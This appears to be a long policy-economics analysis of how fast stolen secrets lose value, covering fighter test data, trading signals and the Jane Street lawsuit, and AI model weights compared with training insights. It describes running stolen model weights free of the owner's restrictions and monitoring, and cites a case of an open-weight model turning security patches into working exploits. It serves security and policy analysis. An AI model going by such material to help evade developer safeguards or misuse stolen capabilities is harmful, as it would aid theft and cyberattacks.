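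This contradicts Gilli and Gilli's forecast that China would not erode the American lead any time soon. It fits their explanation better, since Andrea Gilli told Gady that countries could catch up with time and effort. China had been working on this class of engine since the 1980s, and it still needed some four decades of development despite the stolen designs. Once it had the industry, it could build stealth fighters in large numbers. It is not publicly known how well they would perform against American ones.

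### Countering a weapon instead of copying it

An air force that wants to shoot down a stealth fighter needs to know where the aircraft is easiest to detect, how its radar behaves and what its missiles can do. These facts may fill a few pages of a test report, and the air force can use them without knowing how to make the aircraft's engines.

For example, a defender could use stolen test data on a fighter to decide where to move radars it already has. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft grows with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves. If the data showed that the fighter reflects 16 times as strongly from the side as from the front, a radar that could detect it head-on at 50 kilometres could detect it from the side at 100, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

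Such information can be useful quickly. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar institute, began giving the CIA large amounts of secret material in 1979. According to a CIA history by Barry Royden, the material had led the US Air Force to reverse course on a $70 million electronics package for one of its newest fighters by the end of that year.

Lewis listed the Patriot and THAAD missile defences, the Aegis ship-defence system and the F-35 among the programmes Chinese hackers had compromised, and said the data allowed China to try to develop ways of evading or defeating American defences. The data stolen in the Su Bin case included a flight test plan for the F-35. According to a leaked US intelligence document described by the Washington Free Beacon, China had also obtained the numbers and types of modules in the F-35's radar. A jamming specialist could already use that information,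 although building the aircraft would require far more.

Countering a weapon can also cost much less than copying it. In the interview with Gady, Mauro Gilli accepted that systems that defeat a weapon are often much cheaper than the weapon itself. He added that the weapon's owner can impose costs in return, as when the American B-1 bomber forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defence.

The usual claim that stolen weapon designs are worth little without an industry therefore applies mainly to building the weapon. A state that imports its radars and missiles could use stolen performance data to position them better or change its pilots' tactics, or it could pass the data to an ally with better engineers. Some countermeasures need new hardware, such as a missile with a different sensor, but a state may be able to buy or modify a missile long before it could build a stealth fighter.

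A defender who knows a weapon's weakness may still be unable to exploit it. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reported that China's counter-stealth technologies were unproven or had limitations, such as poor accuracy and vulnerability to jamming. An analyst it quoted still considered Chinese air defences formidable, because they combine data from low-frequency radars, passive detectors and satellites. Outsiders cannot tell how much stolen data contributed to these defences. A better-placed radar or a new jamming setting may stay hidden until a war, unlike a copied aircraft, which eventually appears in photographs.

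## Market data and lawsuits on how fast trading strategies lose value

A firm that copies a trading strategy can reduce the original owner's profits with its first trade, whereas copying a bomber does not affect how well the original flies. How long a strategy stays valuable therefore depends on how many firms use it as well as on its age.

### Two firms trading on one signal

Suppose a fund's signal predicts that a share priced at $100 will be worth $101 by the end of the day. The fund's buying raises the price by $1 for every million shares, and for simplicity everyone pays the final price. If the fund buys 500,000 shares, it pays $100.50 and makes 50 cents on each, or $250,000. That is the most it can make, because buying more would raise the price of every share enough to reduce the total profit.

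If a thief with the same signal buys 250,000 shares, both pay $100.75, so the fund's profit falls by half to $125,000 and the thief makes $62,500. If the fund responds by buying less, each might end up buying about 333,000 shares and making about $111,000. Ten equal competitors would make about $8,000 each.

A second factory that uses a stolen drug process gets the same yield and purity as the first. The owner may lose customers or have to cut its prices, but the process still saves as much on each dose as before. If the thief sells the drug in a country the owner does not serve, the owner may lose nothing.

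### What happens when a signal becomes public

Trading firms rarely reveal how their secret signals perform, so most of the evidence comes from signals that academics have published. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors of American share returns. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the top-ranked fifth of shares and betting against the bottom-ranked fifth.

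With $100 million on each side, the average portfolio would have made about $582,000 a month during the years the original researchers had studied. Between the end of those years and publication, returns were 26 per cent lower, which would have reduced the monthly profit to about $432,000. After publication, returns were 58 per cent lower than in the years studied, which would have reduced it to about $245,000.

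Some of this decline probably has nothing to do with competition. Researchers who test 1,000 meaningless patterns will find about 50 that pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck, and these fail on new data. The effect of such data mining should appear before publication, while few traders know about the predictor. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26 per cent fall before publication as the most that data mining could explain, since traders who read early drafts may have caused some of it. That leaves a fall of at least 32 percentage points attributable to trading by people who learned from the publication.

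By these estimates, 74 per cent of the original return was genuine and 42 per cent remained after publication. Publication therefore removed about 43 per cent of the genuine return, averaged over the roughly 13 years of data that followed. Trading volume and bets against the overpriced shares also increased after publication, which is consistent with investors using the research. Returns fell less where the shares were costly to trade.

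For the first two years after publication, returns stayed at roughly their level just before it. They were about 70 per cent below the original level in the third year and 74 per cent below in the fourth, but only 35 per cent below in the fifth, though McLean and Pontiff caution that estimates for single years are imprecise. Still, a trader who learned of a typical predictor on the day of publication may have had about two years before publication reduced its returns much.

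Rising prices can also hide the start of a decline in a signal's value. When more investors buy the shares that a signal favours, anyone who already owns those shares makes a one-off gain. *Understanding Alpha Decay* (Pénasse, 2022) warns that researchers may mistake this gain for evidence that the signal will keep working. The owner of a slow-moving signal could therefore do unusually well for a while after a thief starts to use it.

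Newer predictors seem to lose more of their value. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) found that the fall in a predictor's return per unit of risk grew by about five percentage points with each later year of publication, so a predictor published in 2005 would on average have lost about 25 points more than one published in 2000. The paper also found that overfitting helped explain which predictors declined most, so faster competition is probably only part of the reason.

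### Markets where publication made little difference

Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, repeated the analysis with 241 predictors of stock returns in 39 markets. In the United States, returns from trading on the predictors fell by 62 to 66 per cent after publication. None of the other 38 markets showed a reliable decline.

Jacobs and Müller think that barriers to trading keep many investors out of foreign markets, so mispricing lasts longer there even when anyone can read about it. They also disagree with McLean and Pontiff about data mining. The predictors did not weaken abroad after the original researchers' data ended, which suggests that most of them were real and that traders caused much of the American decline even before publication.

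A trading signal's shelf life therefore seems to depend on the market as well as the signal. A thief who takes a strategy from an American fund might earn more for longer by using it in a country that few competitors can enter. However, the thief would have to get past the same barriers, some of which may have fallen since 2015, when Jacobs and Müller's data end.

### Strategies in live use

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) covers 1,726 rules-based strategies that ten financial institutions sold to large investors between 2009 and 2025. The institutions marketed each strategy with a backtest, a calculation of how it would have performed on past data. In live trading, the strategies' risk-adjusted annual returns were 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points lower than in the backtests.

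Most of this gap reflected timing, as institutions often launched a strategy after similar ones had done unusually well, and the good conditions did not last. Crowding had a much smaller effect. The number of similar strategies launched around the same time did not predict the average fall in returns, although it affected how well backtests predicted the first six months. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data, but the firm had no financial interest in the strategies.

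A thief who steals a strategy with an impressive backtest may therefore earn less than the backtest showed, even if nobody else is using the strategy. For the same reason, an owner whose profits fall after a theft can't be sure that the thief caused the fall.

Meng and Chen (2026) argue in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* that AI is making trading signals fade much faster, because firms that train similar models on the same data find the same patterns. In their model, a signal's half-life falls from between five and seven years before AI to about 18 months now. Their baseline is a natural decay of 1.2 per cent a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months. To shorten that to 18 months, competition between AI systems has to add about 2.7 percentage points a month, more than twice the natural rate.

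These half-lives come from assumptions about how many firms use AI and how similar their predictions are, and Meng and Chen tested the model on simulated portfolios and returns. The 18 months is best read as a plausible scenario, but it is three times the six months assumed for a trading strategy in the present-value model. Using 18 months in that model would raise the strategy's value from 58 to 168, before subtracting the cost of complementary assets.

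### From published signals to secret ones

Publishing a predictor reveals it to every trading firm at once, whereas a thief usually has good reason to keep it secret. In this respect, the academic data on published predictors probably exaggerate the damage from a single theft.

But the academic predictors are mostly slow. McLean and Pontiff used monthly returns, and Jacobs and Müller left out high-frequency trading. A signal based on price differences that last a fraction of a second may lose its value as soon as a competitor installs a faster connection. Firms also have little reason to publish their best signals, so published signals may be weaker or already familiar to professionals.

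In *101 Formulaic Alphas*, Kakushadze (2016) published the formulas for 101 trading signals, which traders call alphas, with permission from the investment firm WorldQuant. Trading firms rarely disclose such signals. Their average holding periods ranged from about 0.6 to 6.4 days, and 80 were still in use when he wrote.

A signal can remain useful for years even if each trade based on it lasts only a day. Kakushadze's performance data cover 2010 to 2013, and he dated the paper December 2015. If WorldQuant was using all 101 signals at the end of 2013, it had dropped about a fifth of them two years later. At that rate, half would remain in use after nearly six years.

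That calculation is rough because Kakushadze does not say when WorldQuant started or stopped using each signal. A signal can also stay in production after most of its profit has gone. He chose the formulas largely for their simplicity, and he describes many modern signals as "ephemeral". The 80 signals that were still in production are good evidence against the idea that all trading signals expire within months, but they don't show how long a typical one lasts.

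The formulas are also very short. One has 36 characters and bets against shares whose opening price and trading volume have tended to rise together over the previous ten days. A thief could memorise it in a minute. WorldQuant published it while apparently still trading on most of the set, which suggests that one such formula is not worth much.

### The systems around the signals

According to Kakushadze, firms combine hundreds of thousands or even millions of weak signals into one strategy. This saves trading costs. If one signal indicates buying 10,000 shares of a stock and another indicates selling 8,000 shares of the same stock, the firm only has to buy 2,000. A thief who had stolen only the first signal would have to buy all 10,000, and the extra cost might exceed the profit.

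A firm's systems for finding, testing, combining and carrying out trades can remain useful after it has replaced every signal they were built for. For example, better execution software that saves 0.01% on $100 billion of trades a year would be worth $10 million a year, whichever signals the firm uses. Software that cleans price data or detects misleading backtests can also help with each new strategy. Jacopo Credi of Axyon AI, which sells AI-based market predictions, told A-Team Insight's *Testing an Assumption* that his company works on improving "the factory of models" rather than the models themselves.

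These systems probably have a longer shelf life than most signals, though nobody seems to have measured it. They are also harder to transfer because they depend on the owner's databases, network connections and computers. A large competitor that already has its own systems may gain little from a stolen copy, but a new firm could gain much more, particularly if it hires one of the programmers.

Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, took this kind of code in 2009 before leaving to join a start-up. He copied more than 500,000 lines from the bank's high-frequency trading system, including much of its infrastructure. The start-up wanted a working system within about six months, though building one from scratch usually took years. If the code had helped it meet that target, the time saved would have been worth far more than a trading signal that would expire before the system was ready.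 But the FBI arrested Aleynikov about a month after he took the code, so the case does not show how useful it would have been.

An appeals court reversed Aleynikov's federal conviction in 2012. According to Justia's *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the court held that the source code was not a stolen "good" under one law. It also held that the code did not relate to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate commerce under the other, because Goldman used the system itself and did not sell it. Congress amended the second law later that year to cover such code.

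### Jane Street against Millennium

A dispute over Indian options is the closest thing to a natural experiment with a secret strategy. Options are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share index. In February 2024 two traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, left the trading firm Jane Street for the hedge fund Millennium. Jane Street sued them and Millennium in April, claiming they were using a strategy that had earned Jane Street $1 billion in 2023.

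In its *Amended Complaint* (2024), Jane Street said it began the underlying research in 2018, relied on its own research infrastructure, and expanded the team from five people to about 25. If its account is right, two traders could take the result to a competitor that already had capital and trading systems and put it to use within weeks. They could start at the competitor almost immediately because Jane Street does not usually ask employees to sign non-compete agreements. The firm warned that use by a competitor would "quickly reduce or entirely eliminate" the opportunity.

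Jane Street said its profits from the strategy fell by 50 per cent in March, and blamed a competitor's use of the same strategy. The fall matches the one in the example of the fund and the thief, but one bad month can have many causes. Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024) reports that Schadewald denied using any of Jane Street's secrets and suggested that the firm had taken too much risk. Spottiswood also denied wrongdoing.

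The sums are hard to reconcile with Jane Street's explanation. Jane Street claimed to have lost more than $150 million in profits, while Schadewald said that he and Spottiswood had made about $4 million for Millennium by the middle of April. In the earlier example, the thief gains between half and four fifths of what the fund loses. At that ratio, Millennium would have made $75 million to $120 million. A newcomer can destroy more profit than it earns, for instance by bidding prices up too far, but it would be surprising if one that earned so little were the main cause of so large a loss.

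Jane Street's later results also weaken its case. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street's India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024) reported that, according to the defence, the firm's India options team had record results in the months after the traders left. That claim is consistent with figures from India's market regulator, SEBI, which put Jane Street's trading profits there at about $4.3 billion from January 2023 to March 2025. If the $1 billion for 2023 covers the same trading, the firm made about $3.3 billion in the next 15 months, so its average monthly profit more than doubled.

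Those profits don't prove that Millennium did no harm, because the Indian options market was growing quickly and Jane Street might have earned even more without a new competitor. The two sides settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms, as Claims Journal reported, so no court decided whether the traders had taken a secret or how much it was worth. The judge at first doubted that Jane Street had identified a trade secret, but he later dismissed the defendants' claim that the firm had sued in bad faith.

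The lawsuit exposed part of what Jane Street wanted to protect. Jane Street's lawyer told the court that naming even the country involved could help others work out the strategy, but at the same hearing the defendants' lawyers accidentally revealed that it involved Indian options. Knowing where someone had made $1 billion might be enough for a large trading firm to start looking for the same opportunity.

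Press reports about the lawsuit also led SEBI to investigate Jane Street, according to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). In July 2025 SEBI accused the firm of manipulating an index of bank shares by trading heavily in the shares and related futures, and of profiting from much larger positions in options. On one of the days SEBI examined, turnover in the index options was 353 times that in the underlying shares, measured on a comparable basis.

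SEBI temporarily barred Jane Street from the Indian market and ordered the seizure of 48.4 billion rupees, which Fortune (2025) put at $570 million. Jane Street denies manipulation. In its court filings, Jane Street blacked out most of the description of the strategy in the lawsuit, so it is unclear whether that strategy included the trades in SEBI's order. If it did, the strategy lost its value to Jane Street because a regulator intervened, rather than because a competitor copied it.

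SEBI lifted the ban after Jane Street deposited the money. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported on 21 October 2026 that a tribunal had yet to rule on the firm's request for more of SEBI's records. Earlier that month, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026), Jane Street had still not resumed trading in India.

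## Technical assessments of what a stolen AI model is worth to its holder

Unlike a trading strategy, a stolen AI model works equally well no matter how many other people use it. Running it takes little more than suitable chips.

RAND (2024) singled out weights for protection partly because they are the finished result of everything spent on a model. By the estimates it cites, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years and cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Weights are also more practical to protect than architecture or training data, because the files are large and few people need to read them in full. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and training data often come from public sources.

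According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only its architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the arrangement of the model's layers and connections, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The computing power costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A thousand tokens is about 750 words. At that price, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

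### Dollars per gigabyte

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published both a size and a partial cost for one of its open-weight models. Its model card *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists 671 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3.2, the same number as in the original DeepSeek-V3. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, which gives:

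$5.6 million ÷ 671 gigabytes = about $8,300 per gigabyte

The $5.6 million leaves out the research and experiments before the final run. Analysts have estimated that DeepSeek spent about $1.6 billion on servers, which would give $2.4 million per gigabyte. But the company also used those servers for other models, so the full cost of developing V3 probably lies in between. Even $2.4 million per gigabyte is less than a twentieth of the $52 million calculated for the C-17 files.

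A second model gives a similar result for the final run alone. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the French company Mistral trained the model on 4,000 Nvidia chips for roughly two months, or about 5.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed $4 an hour, the run would have cost $23 million, or $23,000 per gigabyte at one byte per parameter.

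Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for the larger Kimi K3, because Moonshot AI has not disclosed how many chips it used or for how long. Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the cost of training an earlier model was hard to quantify because much of it went on research and experiments, according to Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*.

These figures measure what the developer spent. DeepSeek's weights are worth nothing to a thief because anyone can download them, so the figures are useful only as a stand-in for a closed model of similar size. The figures also depend on how precisely the developer stores each parameter. K3 would fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but the mostly four-bit version that Moonshot released fills 1.56 terabytes. If the smaller version works about as well, it has more than three times the value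 density.

### Chips for one user, a team and a company

K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters to produce each token, which reduces calculation by about 96 per cent. But the next token may need different parameters, so the chips have to keep all 2.8 trillion in memory, along with the text of each user's conversation. Memory therefore largely determines how many chips a thief needs.

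One of the smallest published set-ups for a model of this kind comes from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM (2026) reported that DeepSeek-V3.2 fits on two of Nvidia's GB300 chips at four bits per parameter, or on four at eight bits. In a test, the two-chip set-up handled 512 requests at a time. A single user therefore needs almost as much hardware as a small team, although the team will make better use of it.

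Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, needs a bigger machine. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian supercomputer, describes running it on one server with eight H200 chips and 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* describes a set-up with four newer B200 chips that produces about 50 tokens (some 37 words) a second for each user, much faster than people can read.

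vLLM's instructions for running Moonshot AI's K3 model call for at least eight GB300 chips. Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, ran it on 32 older H100s, which are not on vLLM's list of suitable chips, at a price of $64 an hour. A thief could rent the same set-up for $640 for a ten-hour day, or about $561,000 for a full year. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that with 16 GB300s each user gets 118 tokens a second, or 370 when a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them.

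A commercial service runs many copies of the model at once. CoreWeave, another company that rents out chips, uses eight GB300s per copy of K3, so a rack of 72 chips holds up to nine copies. It spreads larger services over several racks. *月之暗面，为什么需要一场闪电式IPO？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the minimum for K3 at 64 H800 chips, twice as many as Hyperstack used, and estimates that serving ten million people a day would take tens of times that number, or even a hundred times. A hundred times that number would be 6,400 chips, which would cost about $112 million a year at Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour.

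In the present-value model, the assumed cost of the complementary assets for stolen weights was 20% of the yearly value, or $20 million where that value is $100 million. Renting Hyperstack's 32 chips for about 36 years would cost $20 million, as would renting 6,400 chips for about nine weeks. The assumed cost is therefore far too high for a private user and too low for a company that wants millions of customers.

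### Software and tools that a bare file lacks

The companies in these examples had help that a thief would not get. DeepSeek publishes its weights with ready-made commands and code for preparing text and running the model. Moonshot and Nvidia worked with vLLM's developers to make K3 run well, and even so, vLLM's launch software relied on several unfinished components. A thief with only a closed model's weights would have to write or adapt such software without the developer's advice.

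How long this takes depends on how unusual the model is. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* notes that the model is built on DeepSeek-V3's architecture, so engineers could reuse much of the software written for DeepSeek. If a stolen model also resembled a public one, the five weeks allowed in the present-value model would probably be enough for a skilled team. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a purpose-built system that stores different parts of a conversation in different ways, some of them on disk. A thief who had to rebuild such a system might need longer or accept a slower model.

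The weights also don't include the tools and instructions that a finished product gives the model, such as those that let it search the web or write and test software over many steps. Public substitutes exist, but the developer may have trained the model to work with its own tools and instructions, so a thief may get somewhat worse results, at least until someone adjusts the substitutes.

### Private use and competition at scale

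Misusing a model privately can be cheap. *Open-weight models*, a page by the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 experiment with the open-weight model GLM 5.3. The model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received them, at a cost on the order of $1,000. Someone with a stolen closed model could do the same work with a more capable system and, as RAND warned, without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

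A rival developer could also study the stolen model or train its own model on the stolen model's answers, a method called distillation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. With stolen weights, a rival could generate as many exchanges as it liked on its own chips. At the speed vLLM measured for DeepSeek-V3.2, two chips would need about 80 days to generate 13 million exchanges with 2,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers.

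Competing with the owner for customers is much harder. Even Moonshot AI, which owned K3, knew how to run it and already had a popular product, lacked the computing power to serve new consumer subscribers. It stopped accepting them on 19 July 2026, days after K3's launch. Huxiu adds that a heavy customer's chip use could cost more in a day than the 59 yuan the customer paid for a month. A thief would face the same costs, plus the risk that customers or the owner would recognise the model.

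Unlike the owner, a thief does not have to recover the cost of developing the model. Huxiu points out that business customers who pay by the token can easily switch suppliers. A thief with plenty of chips could therefore take some of them by charging less, but few organisations have thousands of spare chips and also need to steal a model.

### Chip export controls

The US controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China, introduced in October 2022, should hinder a large service much more than private use. A Chinese group might find 64 H800s, which Nvidia designed for China and could sell there until the US tightened the rules in 2023, but thousands more would be difficult to get. Huxiu reports that demand for AI computing in China rose 417 per cent in the year to early 2026, while supply rose 128 per cent. If supply had matched demand a year earlier, it would now cover about 44 per cent of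 demand.

Chinese-made chips are gradually weakening this constraint. Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese internet company Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on domestic chips. Running one copy of such a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a Chinese thief could presumably run a stolen model of that size without American hardware. The thief would still have to adapt software written for other chips, and Huxiu describes the software and tools for domestic chips as immature. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls can buy time but may not contain dangerous AI capabilities permanently.

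A shortage of chips may also influence what a state chooses to steal. With stolen weights, it can skip the training run, which needs many chips at once. If it steals an insight that halves the computing needed for training, it must still train the model itself, but it gets twice as much training from the chips it has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a country could use stolen algorithms to offset a hardware disadvantage. They point to DeepSeek, which came close to leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power, partly through better methods.

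### RAND's comparison of weights and insights

In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast the immediate capability from stolen weights with the longer-lasting benefit that an insight gives a thief who has the chips, data and talent to train models. Their example of an insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Someone who had learned this method before it was published would have had no new model to run, but could have made each later model much more useful.

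The report draws on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, interviews with eight experts and a literature search. Ten experts attended the workshop in person and another ten gave written answers. Most of these 20 were security specialists, well qualified to judge how secrets leak, but only one had expertise in AI research, so their views are weaker evidence of how much a stolen technique would help a rival laboratory.

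Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its complexity and size, how many people need access to it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can detect it from the model's behaviour. Two others affect its value to a thief: its shelf life and its transferability, or how easily it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. A method of cleaning training data might work for almost any language model, but a trick for making one type of chip run faster may be useless on another.

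Insights can also have a far higher value density than weights. Suppose a one-page, three-kilobyte description of a training method saves a rival a tenth of the cost of a $500 million training run. It would be worth $50 million, or nearly $17 billion per megabyte, which is about seven million times the highest figure for DeepSeek's weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so the most important insights may be just as compact.

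They do not try to measure the impact of stealing particular insights, but they cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year behind needs nearly three times as much computing as the leader to get the same result. Stealing all of the leader's methods would remove that disadvantage, but stealing a single insight would presumably remove only a small part of it.

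### Which theft is worse

Stolen research insights could be valuable because a rival that knew which experiments had worked could skip most of them and repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final training runs of released models. The final runs' share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, similarly puts research and development at about 80 per cent of computing costs and the final model at 20 per cent.

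Suppose each generation of models costs a developer 100, of which the final run accounts for 10. Stolen weights save a rival 100 once. Stolen insights save it 90, because it still has to pay for the run. If a fraction c of the saving carries over from each generation to the next, the total saving is:

90 + 90c + 90c² + … = 90 / (1 − c)

This is more than 100 if c, the share that carries over, is above 0.1. If the final run accounts for 22.6 per cent of the cost, as it did for MiniMax, c would have to be above 0.226. In general, insights are worth more than weights if c is larger than the final run's share of the cost. Many insights probably meet this condition, since developers still use some methods that are several years old.

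But the sum assumes that the thief learns everything the owner learned and that this knowledge can replace all the other spending, some of which paid for generating training data and for models the company never released. If the thief gets only a tenth of the insights, the first saving falls from 90 to 9, and c would have to exceed 0.91 for the total to reach 100.

One argument for the value of stolen weights is that even someone who knows exactly how a model was made needs time and chips to reproduce it. Epoch AI argues that companies with little computing power would stay behind the leaders even if they knew at once how to reproduce each innovation, because they would still need a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the leaders would move further ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai can already learn a great deal from published research and other companies' models, yet still spend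 much more on experiments than on final training runs.

Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier save on experiments by copying what works. If they do, they should spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs than frontier companies do. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it is weak evidence of how much a thief would save.

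Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that weights can also reveal some of the insights used to make them. A thief who studies the weights may learn the model's architecture, though probably not how the developer selected the training data or which experiments failed. The formula above omits the value of this knowledge and of the exchanges a rival could generate with the weights to train its next model.

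The weights are clearly worth more than insights to a criminal group or a small state that cannot train a large model. A large developer with its own chips probably gains more from insights if it can get most of what the owner knows, especially since better models will soon overtake the stolen one. But it might prefer the weights to a handful of techniques, some of which it may already have found itself.

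Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without chips could sell an insight to someone who has them. Arrow's paradox makes that harder than selling weights, because a description of a training method detailed enough to convince a buyer may also be detailed enough to use.

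## Measurements of how fast AI models are superseded

A thief who steals AI weights gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best legal alternative, which depends on the thief's purpose. Someone who wants ordinary programming help can pay for access to the leading closed model, so stealing it saves only the fee. Someone who wants to break into computers needs a model they can run privately and without restrictions, so their legal alternative is the best open-weight model. The lag between open-weight and closed models is therefore the closest available measure of how long stolen weights give such a thief an advantage.

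### Turning a score into months

The simplest way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take an open-weight model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

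These scores are uncertain, with likely ranges of about 148 to 159 for K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, so K2.6 might be the better model. To allow for this, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. By this rule, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score.

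The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data can therefore give a lag of four, six or more than eight months. Six months is probably the best guide to the value of stolen weights, because a model with a one-in-twenty chance of being as good is a poor substitute.

The lag of open-weight models also grows every day until the next good one comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177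 days behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from the design of school examinations. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so that solving a hard task counts for more than solving an easy one. On the scale in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

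odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task 91 per cent of the time.

By this method, GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, twice the average lag Epoch AI found for roughly the same period. The estimates differ partly because CAISI judged a single model, whereas Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available each day and used a lenient rule for deciding when a model had caught up. They also used different tests.

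### Public and private tests

Open-weight models tend to do better on tests that their developers can see in advance. An analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long they took to pass each score threshold after a closed model first passed it. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91 per cent, close to the 93 per cent scored by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On CAISI's unpublished test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos Preview.

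Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. The test's difficulty also matters, because the best models have almost no room left to improve on the science questions. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent on a much harder public test of writing software exploits. Private tests may exaggerate the lag if the testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies with faulty set-ups. But if the private results are closer to the truth, stolen weights keep their advantage for nearly twice as long as public scores indicate.

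### The lag in hacking ability

Governments have paid particular attention to hacking, for which a thief would obviously want a model without safeguards. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

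Other methods give similar figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work. That length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, so the best open-weight model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one could.

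Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat the leading American models on a test of finding known security flaws but trailed two of them at exploiting flaws. Barry combined several hacking tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

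| Assessment | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best on each day | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
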